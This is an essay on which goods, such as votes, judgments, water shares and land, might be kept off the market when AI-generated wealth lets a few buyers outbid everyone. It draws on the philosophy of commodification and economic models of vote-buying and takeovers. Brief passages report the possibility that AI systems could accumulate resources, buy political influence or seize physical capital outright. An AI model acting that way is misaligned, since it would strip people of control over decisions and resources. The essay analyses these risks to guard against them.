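# Which goods to keep off the market when AI-rich buyers can outbid everyone

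## The worry that AI wealth could buy up what others depend on

Most legal systems let people sell nearly everything they own but forbid the sale of a few things. Citizens may not sell their votes, judges may not sell verdicts, and in almost every country patients may accept a donated kidney but may not buy one. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about where to draw the line. Artificial intelligence (AI) reopens the question because it may concentrate wealth in a few people, firms or governments, or in AI systems that hold property themselves. An AI-rich buyer, one whose wealth from AI lets it outbid nearly everyone else, could lawfully buy the things that give other people a say in decisions.

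Suppose the 1,000 households of a town own their water company, with one share and one vote each. A firm that wants the water to cool a data centre offers $20,000 a share, far more than anyone has paid before. The sale is legal and the firm hides nothing. Each household reasons that its single vote almost never decides anything, while $20,000 would clear a debt. Once 501 households have sold, the firm sets the price of water and decides who goes short in a dry summer, even for the 499 households that refused. Some of the sellers may have preferred that nobody sell, but each could decide only about its own share. This is a buyout, in which a buyer gains control of a group through purchases that the members individually accept.

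Events on the Texas coast in 2026 resemble part of this. Elon Musk's company SpaceX has been acquiring land around Starbase, the city at its launch site. The neighbouring city of Brownsville approved the removal of 444 acres from its limits in a deal with the company (Koithan 2026, *Activists call foul over SpaceX's secretive and rushed land deal*). A federal court then declined to stop a swap that gives SpaceX over 700 acres of wildlife refuge for 683 acres of private land (Rowe 2026, *Federal court allows SpaceX and Federal Government to proceed*). In November, Garcia (2026, *SpaceX offers details of proposed Boca Chica State Park purchase*) described the proposed park purchase, which local advocates resisted. The city of Starbase answered that the beach was not for sale (Garcia 2026, *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential land deal*). SpaceX is dealing with public bodies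 rather than residents, and the park purchase is only a proposal, so none of this is a buyout in the sense above. It does show one buyer dealing separately with a city, a state and a federal agency over neighbouring land, without the people who use that land being parties to the deals.

### What a market ban forbids

A market ban forbids selling a good but leaves people free to hold it, use it or give it away, as the kidney rule does. In the water town, a ban would let a household keep its share, vote it and leave it to a daughter, but would void the sale to the firm.

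Other restrictions have different effects. A ban on possession, like the one on heroin, would take the shares away from the households it was supposed to protect. A ban on a particular use would let the firm buy the whole company but stop it from, say, draining the reservoir below a set level. A ban on gifts as well as sales is stricter than a market ban. Elections generally need this stricter rule, under which a citizen who is tired of politics cannot permanently give their vote to a cousin. Lawyers call a good inalienable when its holder cannot transfer it, though some mean only transfer by sale and others mean any transfer.

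Banning only the sale is attractive because it removes the one advantage an AI-rich buyer certainly has, which is money, and interferes with little else. But sellers lose income, and the indebted household does not get its $20,000. Anyone who proposes a market ban has to explain why the household should bear that loss, which depends on how bad the alternative to a ban would be.

### The argument that people could lose influence gradually

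*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how people could become disempowered, meaning no longer able to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, without a coup or a rogue machine. The account begins with where consumers get their money. Somebody in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas gain by supplying it to customers who can pay, and those customers can pay mainly because employers want their work. The paper puts consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP and labour's share at around 60%. An economy with those proportions serves people fairly well, without anybody having designed it to, because businesses need them both as workers and as customers.

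Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. AI may leave them fewer such tasks. People still had to judge which sums were worth doing on a calculator, but AI systems can increasingly make that judgement too. If AI labour replaces human labour, wages stop being the main source of household income, and households lose purchasing power unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. Strikes and boycotts also lose their force, because employers can use AI in place of strikers and boycotters have less spending to withhold.

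Governments have also needed people, as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and Kulveit and colleagues credit that need with much of the pressure to educate citizens and extend political rights. Their precedent for a government that loses this need is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so has less reason to listen to the people it does not tax. The precedent is suggestive, but it does not prove that a government's source of income decides its character. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a good deal, which is a reason to decide early what may be sold.

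Wealth can also buy political and cultural influence. The tobacco industry used its economic power for decades to influence state policy and public attitudes. A company that profits by replacing workers can likewise pay for lobbying and publicity that make replacement easier, then spend the larger profits on more of both. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of feedback to prevent a healthy state or culture from keeping a badly behaved economy in check, since each of the three can corrupt the others.

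Market bans can help keep wealth from becoming political power. Where the law effectively stops money from buying votes or offices, people whose wages fall lose purchasing power but keep those particular forms of influence. However, a ban on sales cannot make a government need its citizens again, so it addresses only part of the argument.

The last part of the account is that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become more expensive even while total output rises. If AI systems also use those resources more productively than people do, owners have a reason to move them out of human use. For example, a field might earn its owner $500 a year growing wheat but $50,000 a year housing servers. The owner wouldn't need to evict the tenant farmer, who couldn't afford the new rent after the next review.

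Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment, and how bad this gets depends on which one occurs. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich by today's standards, perhaps from capital they own or payments from the state, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Excellent growth figures can hide this change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy on paper, because others have outbid them for land and energy or because supply chains for human necessities are no longer profitable.

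Most of the worry about buyouts already arises when people become poorer only relative to the richest buyers. If a household's income doubles while the richest bidder's grows a hundredfold, the household can buy more manufactured goods but is in a worse position at an auction for a single plot of land. A wider wealth gap clearly reduces access to goods like land, but how much it does so is a separate calculation.

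### Who the buyer might be

An AI-rich buyer could be a person, an organisation or a machine, and a rule that restrains one of them may miss another.

Wealth held by a few very rich humans is the familiar case. Each person has a name, a home country and a tax authority, and eventually dies, leaving heirs who may quarrel over the fortune. Rich people may also bid against each other, which raises the prices sellers get and can keep any one buyer from taking everything. These limits don't make a concentrated fortune safe, but courts and legislatures have dealt with such fortunes for centuries.

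Firms are hard to restrict because they outlast their founders and can buy through subsidiaries. States are also hard to restrict, since they write and enforce the bans themselves. A government funded by AI profits could buy up land or newspapers and exempt itself from any rule that stood in the way. An ordinary statute gives little protection against such a buyer, so a market ban would need a constitution and courts that the government could not easily override.

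AI systems that own property are the least familiar buyers. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some systems will effectively own themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, discusses "A-corps", corporations that AI systems would run. It considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources until AIs controlled a large part of the economy. Part of its reply is that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That may well be right, but it assumes that an A-corp could not buy votes, representatives or regulators. The reply therefore depends on bans on buying and selling political power that work even against a buyer that may be richer than any today.

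Owning all the capital at the start would not be enough to protect humans. If AI holders gained 1% of the remaining human share in each round of reinvestment, that share would halve in about 69 rounds, even if human fortunes kept growing in absolute terms. Rapid growth would shorten the rounds, so this would happen sooner.

A ban on selling restrains only buyers that pay for what they want, so it would not help if AI seized resources instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a human economy and an AI economy running in parallel on a finite planet and coming into conflict over energy, land or minerals. Sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights and seize all physical capital. The paper sets this possibility aside before it compares policies, and an analysis of market bans has to do the same.

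### How concentrated AI wealth is in late 2026

No general buyout has happened. The available figures show that income has been shifting away from wages for a long time and that AI companies' revenue and spending have risen very fast, but the connection between the two trends is still weak.

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

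A second official measure divides labour compensation by output in the nonfarm business sector, so its percentages are not interchangeable with those of the first. This share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had been 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. The Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows that the share was 1.6% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a drop of a little under one percentage point.

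AI can explain only a small part of this decline. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the same series from a high of 66.2% in late 1960 and shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall since 2000 came before today's AI existed. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of well-paid manufacturing work overseas, and more recently to automation and potentially AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

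A falling labour share also does not show how many people own the capital that gains from it, since returns to capital go to pension savers as well as billionaires. The labour share is an early indicator of the loss of wage income that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a poor measure of who could outbid whom.

Company accounts give more direct evidence about the buyers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors that it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). By the end of October, its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $81 billion. Its filing also lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81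 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

Those commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at the October rate, and the company expects to incur roughly half of them by the end of 2030. They are promises to pay rather than cash on hand, but they show that a single AI company can already place orders on the scale of a national infrastructure programme. So far the orders are for computing, which needs land and electricity.

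### Whether cheap goods would make being outbid harmless

Being outbid matters less when the next best thing costs almost nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the prospect of longer healthy lives and enough material abundance to give everyone "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy". If that happens, a family that loses a house to an AI-rich buyer may be disappointed but otherwise fine. Market bans could even do harm in such a world, because they would stop rich buyers from transferring wealth to ordinary people by overpaying for their assets.

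Much of this could be true. Kulveit and colleagues expect that cognition may become cheap and entertainment abundant, even in their darker scenarios. The supply of many goods that look fixed can also grow, since builders can add floors and utilities can add power stations. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the dangers of the same period, so its picture of abundance doesn't show that concentrated power would be harmless.

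Some goods stay scarce even when production is cheap. Nobody can make more riverfront land beside a particular town, and mineral deposits are finite. Electricity supply can grow, but new plants and grid connections take time, and until they are ready the highest bidders can take what there is. Human attention is also limited, because each person has at most 24 hours of it to give in a day.

Personal data is an odder case, since copying it costs nothing and AI will presumably make more of it. But a person's control over who holds their medical history is scarce, and a refund after a sale does not restore that control.

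Votes and public offices stay scarce however rich a society becomes. Giving every citizen two votes would leave each with the same influence as before, and a rich city still has only one mayor. A household in the water town with ten times its present income could buy a better car and better medicine, but it would still have one vote in a thousand on the water company, or none if it had sold its share.

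## Deciding which sales would hand over power

Outbidding everyone for a racehorse disappoints some other racing enthusiasts, but outbidding everyone in the water town gives the buyer a say over the lives of 499 households that sold nothing. Philosophers and economists have offered several reasons for refusing a sale, mostly in arguments about kidneys, surrogate motherhood and votes. Some of these reasons become stronger as the richest buyer grows richer than everyone else. AI wealth gives no new cause to act on the others, which would be just as strong if everyone were equally wealthy.

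### Money that crosses into other parts of life

In *Money and commodities*, a chapter of *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer asks what money can buy before he asks who should have how much of it, because the second question matters less if money buys little. A society in which money bought only yachts and holidays could tolerate very unequal incomes. Walzer worries about dominance, which occurs when people who hold one good can use it to command goods of quite different kinds. Money is the good most likely to become dominant because nearly everyone accepts it.

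Walzer's remedy is the blocked exchange, which lets citizens be rich but stops them from buying certain things. According to *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of the chapter, his list includes human beings, political power, criminal justice, freedom of speech, marriage rights, and exemptions from jury duty and military service.

A widening wealth gap makes this worry more serious, as the sale of exemptions from military service shows. In his lectures *What Money Can't Buy* (1998), the political philosopher Michael Sandel describes the Union's draft in the American Civil War, under which a drafted man could hire a substitute or pay the government a flat $300 for an exemption. That was about a year's wages for a labourer, 1% of a $30,000 fortune, and 0.01% of a $3 million fortune. As the top fortunes grow, the fee becomes trivial for their owners, while the labourer still can't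 afford it.

The list is harder to defend than the idea behind it. Walzer bases the limits of money on what a society already understands its goods to mean, but people often don't share an understanding. A critical review of his book in The New York Review of Books points out that people who agree on providing some medical care for everyone still disagree about heart transplants. Waldron (1995) argues in *Money and Complex Equality* that we should question and re-examine the meanings of goods. A shared understanding is even harder to find for something new, such as a large collection of genetic records, because no society has had long to form a view of it.

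According to the same review, wealth influences politics mostly by buying television time, not votes. A country could enforce every item on Walzer's list, and a rich buyer could still get the same result by buying something the list leaves out. This is a good reason to look at what a purchase lets the buyer do, whatever kind of good it is.

### Weak sellers, and people who never sold

Debra Satz, a philosopher at Stanford, pays more attention to the people in a market than to the meaning of what they trade. In *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of her book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she describes four features that make a market noxious, any of which may be enough if it is severe:

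- Weak agency: people lack important information about the deal, or others make it on their behalf.
- Vulnerability: one side is desperate, or needs the good far more than the other does.
- Extreme harm to individuals, such as destitution.
- Extreme harm to society, as when a market makes people servile or undermines democratic government.

Her example of diamonds sold to fund civil wars shows how the features combine. The harm is extreme, and many of the people who suffer it have no part in the trade. The objection doesn't depend on what diamonds mean to anybody.

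A growing wealth gap most directly increases vulnerability. Satz describes a famine in Bangladesh in which rice became too expensive for poor people. Richer households were safe, partly because their tenants paid rent in rice. No seller had to cheat anyone for this to happen. A very rich buyer who wanted the rice to make fuel could have caused the same hunger by paying more for it.

In the water town, the sellers know what they are selling and get an excellent price, but the 499 other households bear most of the harm. Satz's framework covers those households because she counts agency as weak when a deal seriously affects people who take no part in it.

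Satz gives two reasons to ban the sale of votes. The first is that the poor would sell far more often than the rich, so political power would become concentrated among a few people. This reason gets stronger as fortunes grow. The second comes from a republican view of democracy, in which voters decide together what is good for everyone and a vote is not a private possession to trade. This reason would hold even if all citizens had the same income. In a later essay, *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets* (2023), she applies it to an ideal vote market, with full information and equal bargaining power, and still objects that voters would be selling something they don't fully own as individuals.

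The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brings out a further problem. In *Five Objections to Commodification* (2026), he sorts the objections to turning things into goods for sale into five sets:

- Some preferences are illicit, such as an employer's wish to "buy" the right to harass an employee.
- Sales can create collective action problems, as with the right to vote.
- Sales can offend against equality, for instance if a city gave access to its parks to whoever would pay most.
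- Buyers and sellers may lack information or reason badly.
- A market may corrode the good itself.

Sunstein is wary of all five. He thinks allowing sales often increases freedom and welfare, and that critics frequently overstate their case or rely on doubtful facts.

The collective action objection fits the water town best, because each household can decide only about its own share. A buyer with modest funds can't take advantage of this, because it would have to pay hundreds of households at once. So the problem may go unnoticed for decades, until somebody can afford to exploit it.

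Sunstein's objection about information probably gets stronger too, if the buyer's AI can estimate the future value of a mineral deposit or a set of medical records much better than the seller can. His point about illicit preferences changes less, because harassment is no more acceptable at a low price, although a larger offer would tempt more employees to put up with it.

### Why cash may not protect necessities

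Economists usually prefer to deal with inequality by giving poor people money and letting them decide what to buy. James Tobin, a Keynesian economist, partly agreed. According to Dimand (2003), Tobin supported cash payments to people on low incomes in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, but he also wanted goods essential to life to be distributed equally outside the market. People could then have unequal amounts of other goods, but not of the essentials. Tobin also knew that a standard economic argument could easily support a sale that should not be allowed. Satz quotes his remark that any good second-year graduate student could prove that trading votes benefits both buyer and seller.

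Whether cash grants are enough depends on whether producers can supply more of the good. Suppose a town's reservoir holds just enough for its 1,000 households, and each can spend at most $100 a month on water. A data centre will pay $300 for the amount one household uses. A monthly grant of $100 raises each household's limit to $200, but the data centre still outbids them. If the town could drill new wells cheaply, the high bids would pay for more water and the grant might be enough.

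In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a reply to Sandel in Boston Review, Satz argues that there is a strong initial case for allowing a market that greatly increases the supply of something people need, but that we may want another way to distribute it if the supply is fixed. A wider wealth gap therefore strengthens Tobin's reason for limiting the market mainly where supply is slow to respond.

### Whether a price spoils the good

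Sandel separates two objections that people often confuse. The coercion objection is that poverty can make an agreement not fully voluntary, as when a peasant sells a kidney to feed a starving family. The corruption objection is that buying and selling degrades certain goods, whoever the parties are. If selling a kidney violates the dignity of the human body, it is wrong for a millionaire as well as for a peasant.

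Fairer background conditions would answer the coercion objection but, Sandel argues, not the corruption objection. So a wider wealth gap doesn't directly strengthen the corruption objection either. It may do so indirectly, because Sandel also applies that objection to civic duties. If more people become rich enough to buy their way out of these duties, fewer citizens will perform them together, and the total damage will grow even though each purchase is no worse than before.

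Elizabeth Anderson's case against paid surrogacy, which Sandel discusses, shows in detail what corruption could mean. The contract requires a woman to suppress any love she feels for the child she is carrying, which in Anderson's view diverts her labour from the bond that pregnancy should promote. Anderson also argues more broadly that people value different goods in different ways, and that to do so freely they may need separate spheres of life, with some limits on markets. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Commodification and the Freedom to Enjoy a Common Social Meaning* (2015) quotes this argument to criticise it.

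In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin called goods banned from the market "market-inalienable". A later piece, *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, presents Walzer's concern with "desperate exchanges" as one view of what can make a sale wrong. Lis-Clarke's *Money, markets and meaning* (2026) describes Radin's own theory as concerned with how treating things as commodities can stop people from flourishing.

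Satz doubts that we can decide which markets to forbid by asking whether they corrupt what is sold. People sell spaghetti without denying that food is a basic need, and a paid carer can love the children in her care. She also points to a chain of kidney transplants that linked 60 people. Patients' friends and relatives gave kidneys to strangers so that the patients they knew would receive one in return. People react to this exchange of body parts quite differently than they do to a kidney market. Satz says this is because money couldn't buy a place in the chain, so rich and poor had the same standing.

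The disagreement continues. In *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025), Panitch argues that the leading corruption and equality arguments both fail to justify the bans their supporters want, especially on markets in the body, and offers an argument from justice instead. Lis-Clarke defends objections based on the meaning of goods but thinks that whether they are sound depends on the facts of each case. Lis-Clarke seems right about this last point, which makes corruption a poor general guide to what an AI-rich buyer should not own.

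Some critics claim that trading makes people care less about the harm they cause, which experiments can test. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech had participants choose between receiving money and saving a laboratory mouse. About 46% of those who decided alone let the mouse die for €10. Other participants bargained over €20 in buyer-seller pairs, and the mouse died if they struck a deal. About 72% of these sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, about 76% did.

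In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reproduced the main difference but found that repetition caused it, not market interaction. The traders had had repeated chances to make a deal, while the people who decided alone had chosen only once, and new versions of the experiment separated the two factors. Real markets also offer repeated temptations, so they could still erode people's morals. But the result removes the best-known laboratory evidence that trading itself corrupts people. Neither experiment paired a very rich buyer with a poor seller, so we can't tell from them whether a larger wealth gap would make matters worse.

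### The reply that payment adds nothing wrong

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject the search for goods that people may have but must not sell. In *What the Commodification Debate Is and Is Not About*, a chapter of their book *Markets without Limits*, they say the best available evidence suggests that markets improve people's character. Their central argument doesn't depend on that evidence. In another chapter, *If You May Do It for Free*, they argue that you may do for money whatever you may do for free.

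They allow for two kinds of apparent exception. First, there are things nobody should have. Selling child pornography, for example, is wrong because possessing it is wrong. Second, a sale can violate a separate duty. It is wrong to sell a baseball bat to a man who has just announced that he will kill someone with it, but it would be equally wrong to give him the bat. The payment doesn't create the wrong in either case. They extend this reasoning to votes, arguing that someone who may vote a certain way for free may also take money to do so.

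Their claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. It is mainly about what is morally permissible, so it leaves room for heavy regulation. They also deny that owning something always includes a right to sell it. For example, Brennan belongs to a pool club and may sell his membership only to whoever buys his house, at a price the club sets.

Goods that people may use but not give away, such as votes and judicial office, are a useful test. A judge may decide a case but may not lend the position to a friend. The principle doesn't permit anyone to sell these rights, because nobody may transfer them even for free. It helps here to separate the transfer of a good from its sale, a distinction that *Moral limits of what exactly* credits to Radin.

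A bribe is a harder case, since the judge keeps her position and sells only the way she uses it. She may rule for a company without payment if the law supports it, so the principle seems to let her take the company's money for the same ruling. Brennan and Jaworski could answer that a judge's duty of impartiality rules out such payments. That answer is sensible, but it relies far more on the duty than on the general principle, so we still have to ask which other positions carry duties to people outside the deal.

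Shares in the water company pose the opposite problem. A household may give its share to a daughter, so by the principle it may also sell the share to the firm. Satz would reply that we should judge general practices as well as single acts. In her example of child labour, one poor family may gain by sending its children to work, but when many families do so, adult wages fall and the others can hardly avoid doing the same. Similarly, one household's sale changes little, but 501 sales change who controls the water.

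Brennan and Jaworski have a fair answer to this as well. If 501 households gave their shares to the firm as presents, the other 499 would be no better off, so the real problem is the concentration of control. But hundreds of unrelated households don't give their shares to the same company, whereas a buyer can pay them to sell. A legislator can accept that payment isn't wrong in itself and still restrict it because it is the practical way to gain control. Their argument is a reason to consider a milder rule, though, such as a limit on how many shares any one owner may hold. This would prevent the takeover while letting the indebted household sell to somebody else.

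### Four questions about a sale

The objections that grow stronger as the wealth gap widens mostly concern inequality and harm to people outside the deal. They suggest four questions for deciding whether a sale would hand over power. The test combines these objections, and none of the authors above proposes it in this form.

**Does the good give power over people who did not sell?** This question comes first because, if the answer is no, the sale makes the buyer richer or happier but not more powerful. The answer should be based on everything the buyer could accumulate, not just one share or one plot of land.

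**Can anyone make more of the good?** If so, people who lose one auction can wait for new supply, and high prices may speed it up. The length of the wait also matters, as it does with electricity.

**Can those affected leave?** Satz recalls Adam Smith's argument that markets freed workers from dependence on a single lord by giving them a thousand customers, none of whom had much power over them. A buyer who controls a town's only water supply makes its residents dependent on a single owner again. Leaving also has to be realistic for the poorest people affected. A family may be legally free to move away but unable to sell its house for enough to buy one elsewhere.

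**Can anyone undo the sale?** Mistakes matter less when people can correct them. Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, propose letting holders of some goods transfer them while keeping a permanent right to take them back without penalty. This would help a seller who regrets a private deal, but it would protect less well against a buyout, because the sellers would have to act together. A careful firm would buy 600 shares instead of 501, so 100 households would have to take theirs back before it lost its majority, and by then it might have signed away the water for thirty years.

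The reason to consider restricting a sale is that it would give the buyer power over people other than the seller, and the case is stronger if supply is fixed, people can't leave and nobody can reverse the sale. The test doesn't cover harm to sellers. Someone who sells a kidney out of desperation may suffer badly without giving the buyer power over anyone else, so Satz's other concerns still apply. Even when the answers to all four questions are bad, a ban may not be the best response, because Satz and Sandel both warn that a ban can sometimes do more harm than the market it forbids.

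Fewer than forty Vermeers survive, and nobody can make another. If an AI-rich buyer pays $500 million for one and hangs it in a private house, the public loses the chance to see it. But the buyer can't use the painting to tax anyone, evict anyone or cut off their water. People who wanted to see it can visit other paintings, and a museum may buy it back one day. Even someone who bought every surviving Vermeer would gain no authority over other people. There may be reasons to keep great art on public display, but preventing disempowerment isn't one of them.

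Now suppose a tenant is fighting eviction by a company, and the company pays the judge $1 million to rule in its favour. The ruling binds the tenant, who sold nothing, and in some legal systems it may also bind people in later cases. Courts can hear more cases, but they can't give the tenant a second valid judgment alongside this one. The tenant can't opt out of the court's authority either. An appeal might reverse the ruling, but only if someone discovers the bribe and the appeal judges refuse bribes. By then the tenant may already have lost the home.

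Selling the judgment does badly on every question, and a wider wealth gap makes it worse, since the company could afford to buy one in every case it fights. The corruption objection also counts against the sale. People accept a court's decision partly because it is supposed to rest on the law and the evidence, and a decision sold to the highest bidder doesn't give them that reason to accept it. Even if selling judgments is banned, the company can still hire much better lawyers than the tenant can afford, and Satz includes legal representation among the markets that need special attention in a democracy.

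## Estimating what control would cost a rich buyer

A dangerous sale needs no restriction if nobody could afford to buy. The price of control ranges from almost nothing to more than the good is worth. It is easiest to calculate for a good in fixed supply, where one bidder can get more only if others get less.

### How much of a fixed good the richer bidder gets

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which automation keeps making one kind of good cheaper while the supply of another, such as land, cannot grow. People start with some money, and some also own land. After paying for the cheap goods, they divide what is left between renting land and buying everything else. A person's purchasing power is the money they have left after paying for the cheap goods, not counting any rent they receive.

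The symbol δ (delta) stands for the weight people put on the fixed good. At δ = 0.5, everyone spends half of their remaining budget on land. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Each person's budget is their purchasing power plus the rent from any land they own, and they spend the fraction δ of it on land.
2. Somebody uses every acre, so total spending on land equals total rent. If Z is everyone's purchasing power and R is total rent, then R = δ(Z + R), which gives R = δZ/(1 − δ).
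3. A person's share of the land is their own spending on it divided by R. Putting in the value of R gives the formula:

*share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of ownership*

Suppose an AI-rich buyer has 90% of the purchasing power in a district of 1,000 acres but owns only 10% of the land. If δ is 0.5, the buyer uses 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of the land. If total purchasing power before rent is $1 million a year, total rent is also $1 million, or $1,000 an acre. The buyer has $900,000 plus $100,000 in rent, spends half of that on land, and gets 500 acres. The other residents have only $100,000 plus $900,000 in rent from their 900 acres, so they also have $1 million and can spend half of it on the other 500 acres.

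Owning land therefore protects people quite well. Even if the buyer held all the purchasing power, its share of the district would rise only to 55%, because high bids enrich the landowners it is bidding against. Tenants lack this protection because their share depends only on their purchasing power. Owners lose it if they sell. A buyer with 90% of the purchasing power and 60% of the land would use 75% of the district.

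It also matters whether the same people are rich in both money and land. Song simulated 200 people and then gave everyone the same amount of land. Inequality in access halved when the people with the most money had also owned the most land. When the people with the least money had owned the most land, equalizing land made access less equal, because their land had been making up for their lack of money.

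In this model, automation raises the rent on land, which remains scarce, only if people spend less in total on the automated goods and so have more money to bid for it. Suppose the price of an automated good falls by 90%. If people then buy five times as much of it, they spend half what they did before, and rents rise. Rents fall if they instead buy twenty times as much, because their spending on it doubles.

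The formula makes the strong assumptions that everyone puts the same weight on land, supply never responds to price, and all bidders take the going rent as given. A buyer with 90% of the purchasing power would surely notice that its own bids raise the rent, and might hold back to keep it low. The simulations use invented numbers, so they check the algebra but are not forecasts. The biggest gap for the present question, which Song points out, is that the model covers income from ownership but leaves out the power to exclude people or set an agenda. The model therefore doesn't capture how holding half the votes on a district's council differs from using half the district's land.

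### How a majority can cost almost nothing

Buying enough votes to pass a decision can cost much less than the damage the decision does. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for very little and cover it in houses, which all three would hate. She promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus enough to cover their whole loss if their vote changes the result. All three vote yes. Two votes would have been enough, so no single vote changed the result and the developer owes only three pennies.

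The scheme also works on larger groups. Suppose 101 people vote on a proposal that would cost each of them $1,000. The buyer offers each person $1,001 for a yes vote that proves pivotal and $1 for one that doesn't. A voter can face three situations:

- Fewer than 50 of the others vote yes. The proposal fails either way, and a yes vote earns $1.
- More than 50 of the others vote yes. The proposal passes and the voter loses $1,000 either way, but a yes vote earns $1.
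- Exactly 50 of the others vote yes. A no vote defeats the proposal and leaves the voter with nothing gained or lost. A yes vote passes it, costing $1,000 and earning $1,001.

Each voter is $1 better off voting yes in every situation, so all 101 accept. Nobody's vote is pivotal, and the buyer pays $101 for a decision that costs the voters $101,000. Talking it over beforehand doesn't help them, because anyone who promises to vote no still gains $1 by breaking the promise.

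The buyer's wealth matters even though the buyer spends hardly any of it. If exactly 51 people voted yes, every one of those votes would be pivotal and the buyer would owe $51,051. Voters have to believe the buyer could and would pay this. A very rich buyer with a reputation to protect can make that promise more convincingly than a poor one.

Dal Bó treats this result as a benchmark and then shows how the price rises when its assumptions fail. One assumption is that the buyer can see how each person voted, which is one reason for the secret ballot. If the buyer can pay only for the outcome of the vote, or only a flat sum for each yes vote, it must fully compensate a majority. That would cost about 51 × $1,000 = $51,000, which is still only about half of the voters' combined loss.

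The scheme also assumes that people care about the outcome but not about how they themselves vote. If each person needs another $100 to make up for the guilt or embarrassment of voting yes, the price rises from $101 to roughly $10,100. Voters can push the price far higher if they can sign binding agreements with each other, for instance to fine anyone who votes yes. A unanimity rule makes every yes vote pivotal, so the buyer has to pay the full $101,000. Competition from a second buyer also means the purchase is no longer nearly free, although Dal Bó notes that even a small entry cost may keep rivals away.

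In the water town, 501 shares at $20,000 each would cost the firm about $10 million. But the firm may not need the shares, because it could ask the households to approve a thirty-year supply contract and make each of them a pivotal offer. If the ballot were open and the households couldn't make binding agreements with one another, a thousand yes votes would cost the firm $1,000.

### When small owners hold out for more

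Small owners can be a serious obstacle to a takeover. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, studied companies with many small shareholders and poor managers. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10, and a bidder that could raise them to $15 by running the company better offers $12. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan explain that shareholders who expect the improvement would rather keep their shares than sell below the new value. If everyone waits for the $15, the bid fails, even though it would have left them all better off. Offering $15 would leave the bidder no profit on the shares it buys.

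The result is weaker when nobody can be sure whether a bid will succeed. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* shows that some low bids can then succeed.

Land buyers face a related problem when they need adjoining plots. In 1964, Walt Disney wanted a large area of Florida swampland with hundreds of owners. The American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016) recounts how his company bought thousands of acres cheaply through shell companies, until a newspaper broke the story in October 1965 and nearby prices soared.

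Owners who know that a buyer is combining plots get more for their land. Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, found that land bought to be joined with other plots in Los Angeles sold for 15% to 40% more than other land. Within a single project, owners of smaller plots got more per square foot. Cunningham estimated an 18% premium in the Seattle area, which also fell as a plot's share of the site grew. Both studies measure prices only in completed sales, so they miss the projects that holdouts stopped.

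A premium of that size would not deter many AI-rich buyers. On the field in the first section, where servers would earn a hundred times as much as wheat, a buyer could pay 40% extra, or several times the farm price, and still make a large profit. Owners who hold out for a higher price get a share of that gain but don't prevent the purchase. Only an owner who refuses every offer can prevent it. In 2005, Edith Macefield turned down $750,000 for her house in Seattle, but the developers changed their plans and built a shopping mall around three sides of it.

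### What makes owners sell cheaply or hold out

The cost of control depends heavily on what a holding will be worth to an owner who keeps it after the buyer takes control. In the takeover example, the remaining shares rise to $15, so shareholders wait. If the buyer plans to use its control against the remaining owners, they have a reason to sell.

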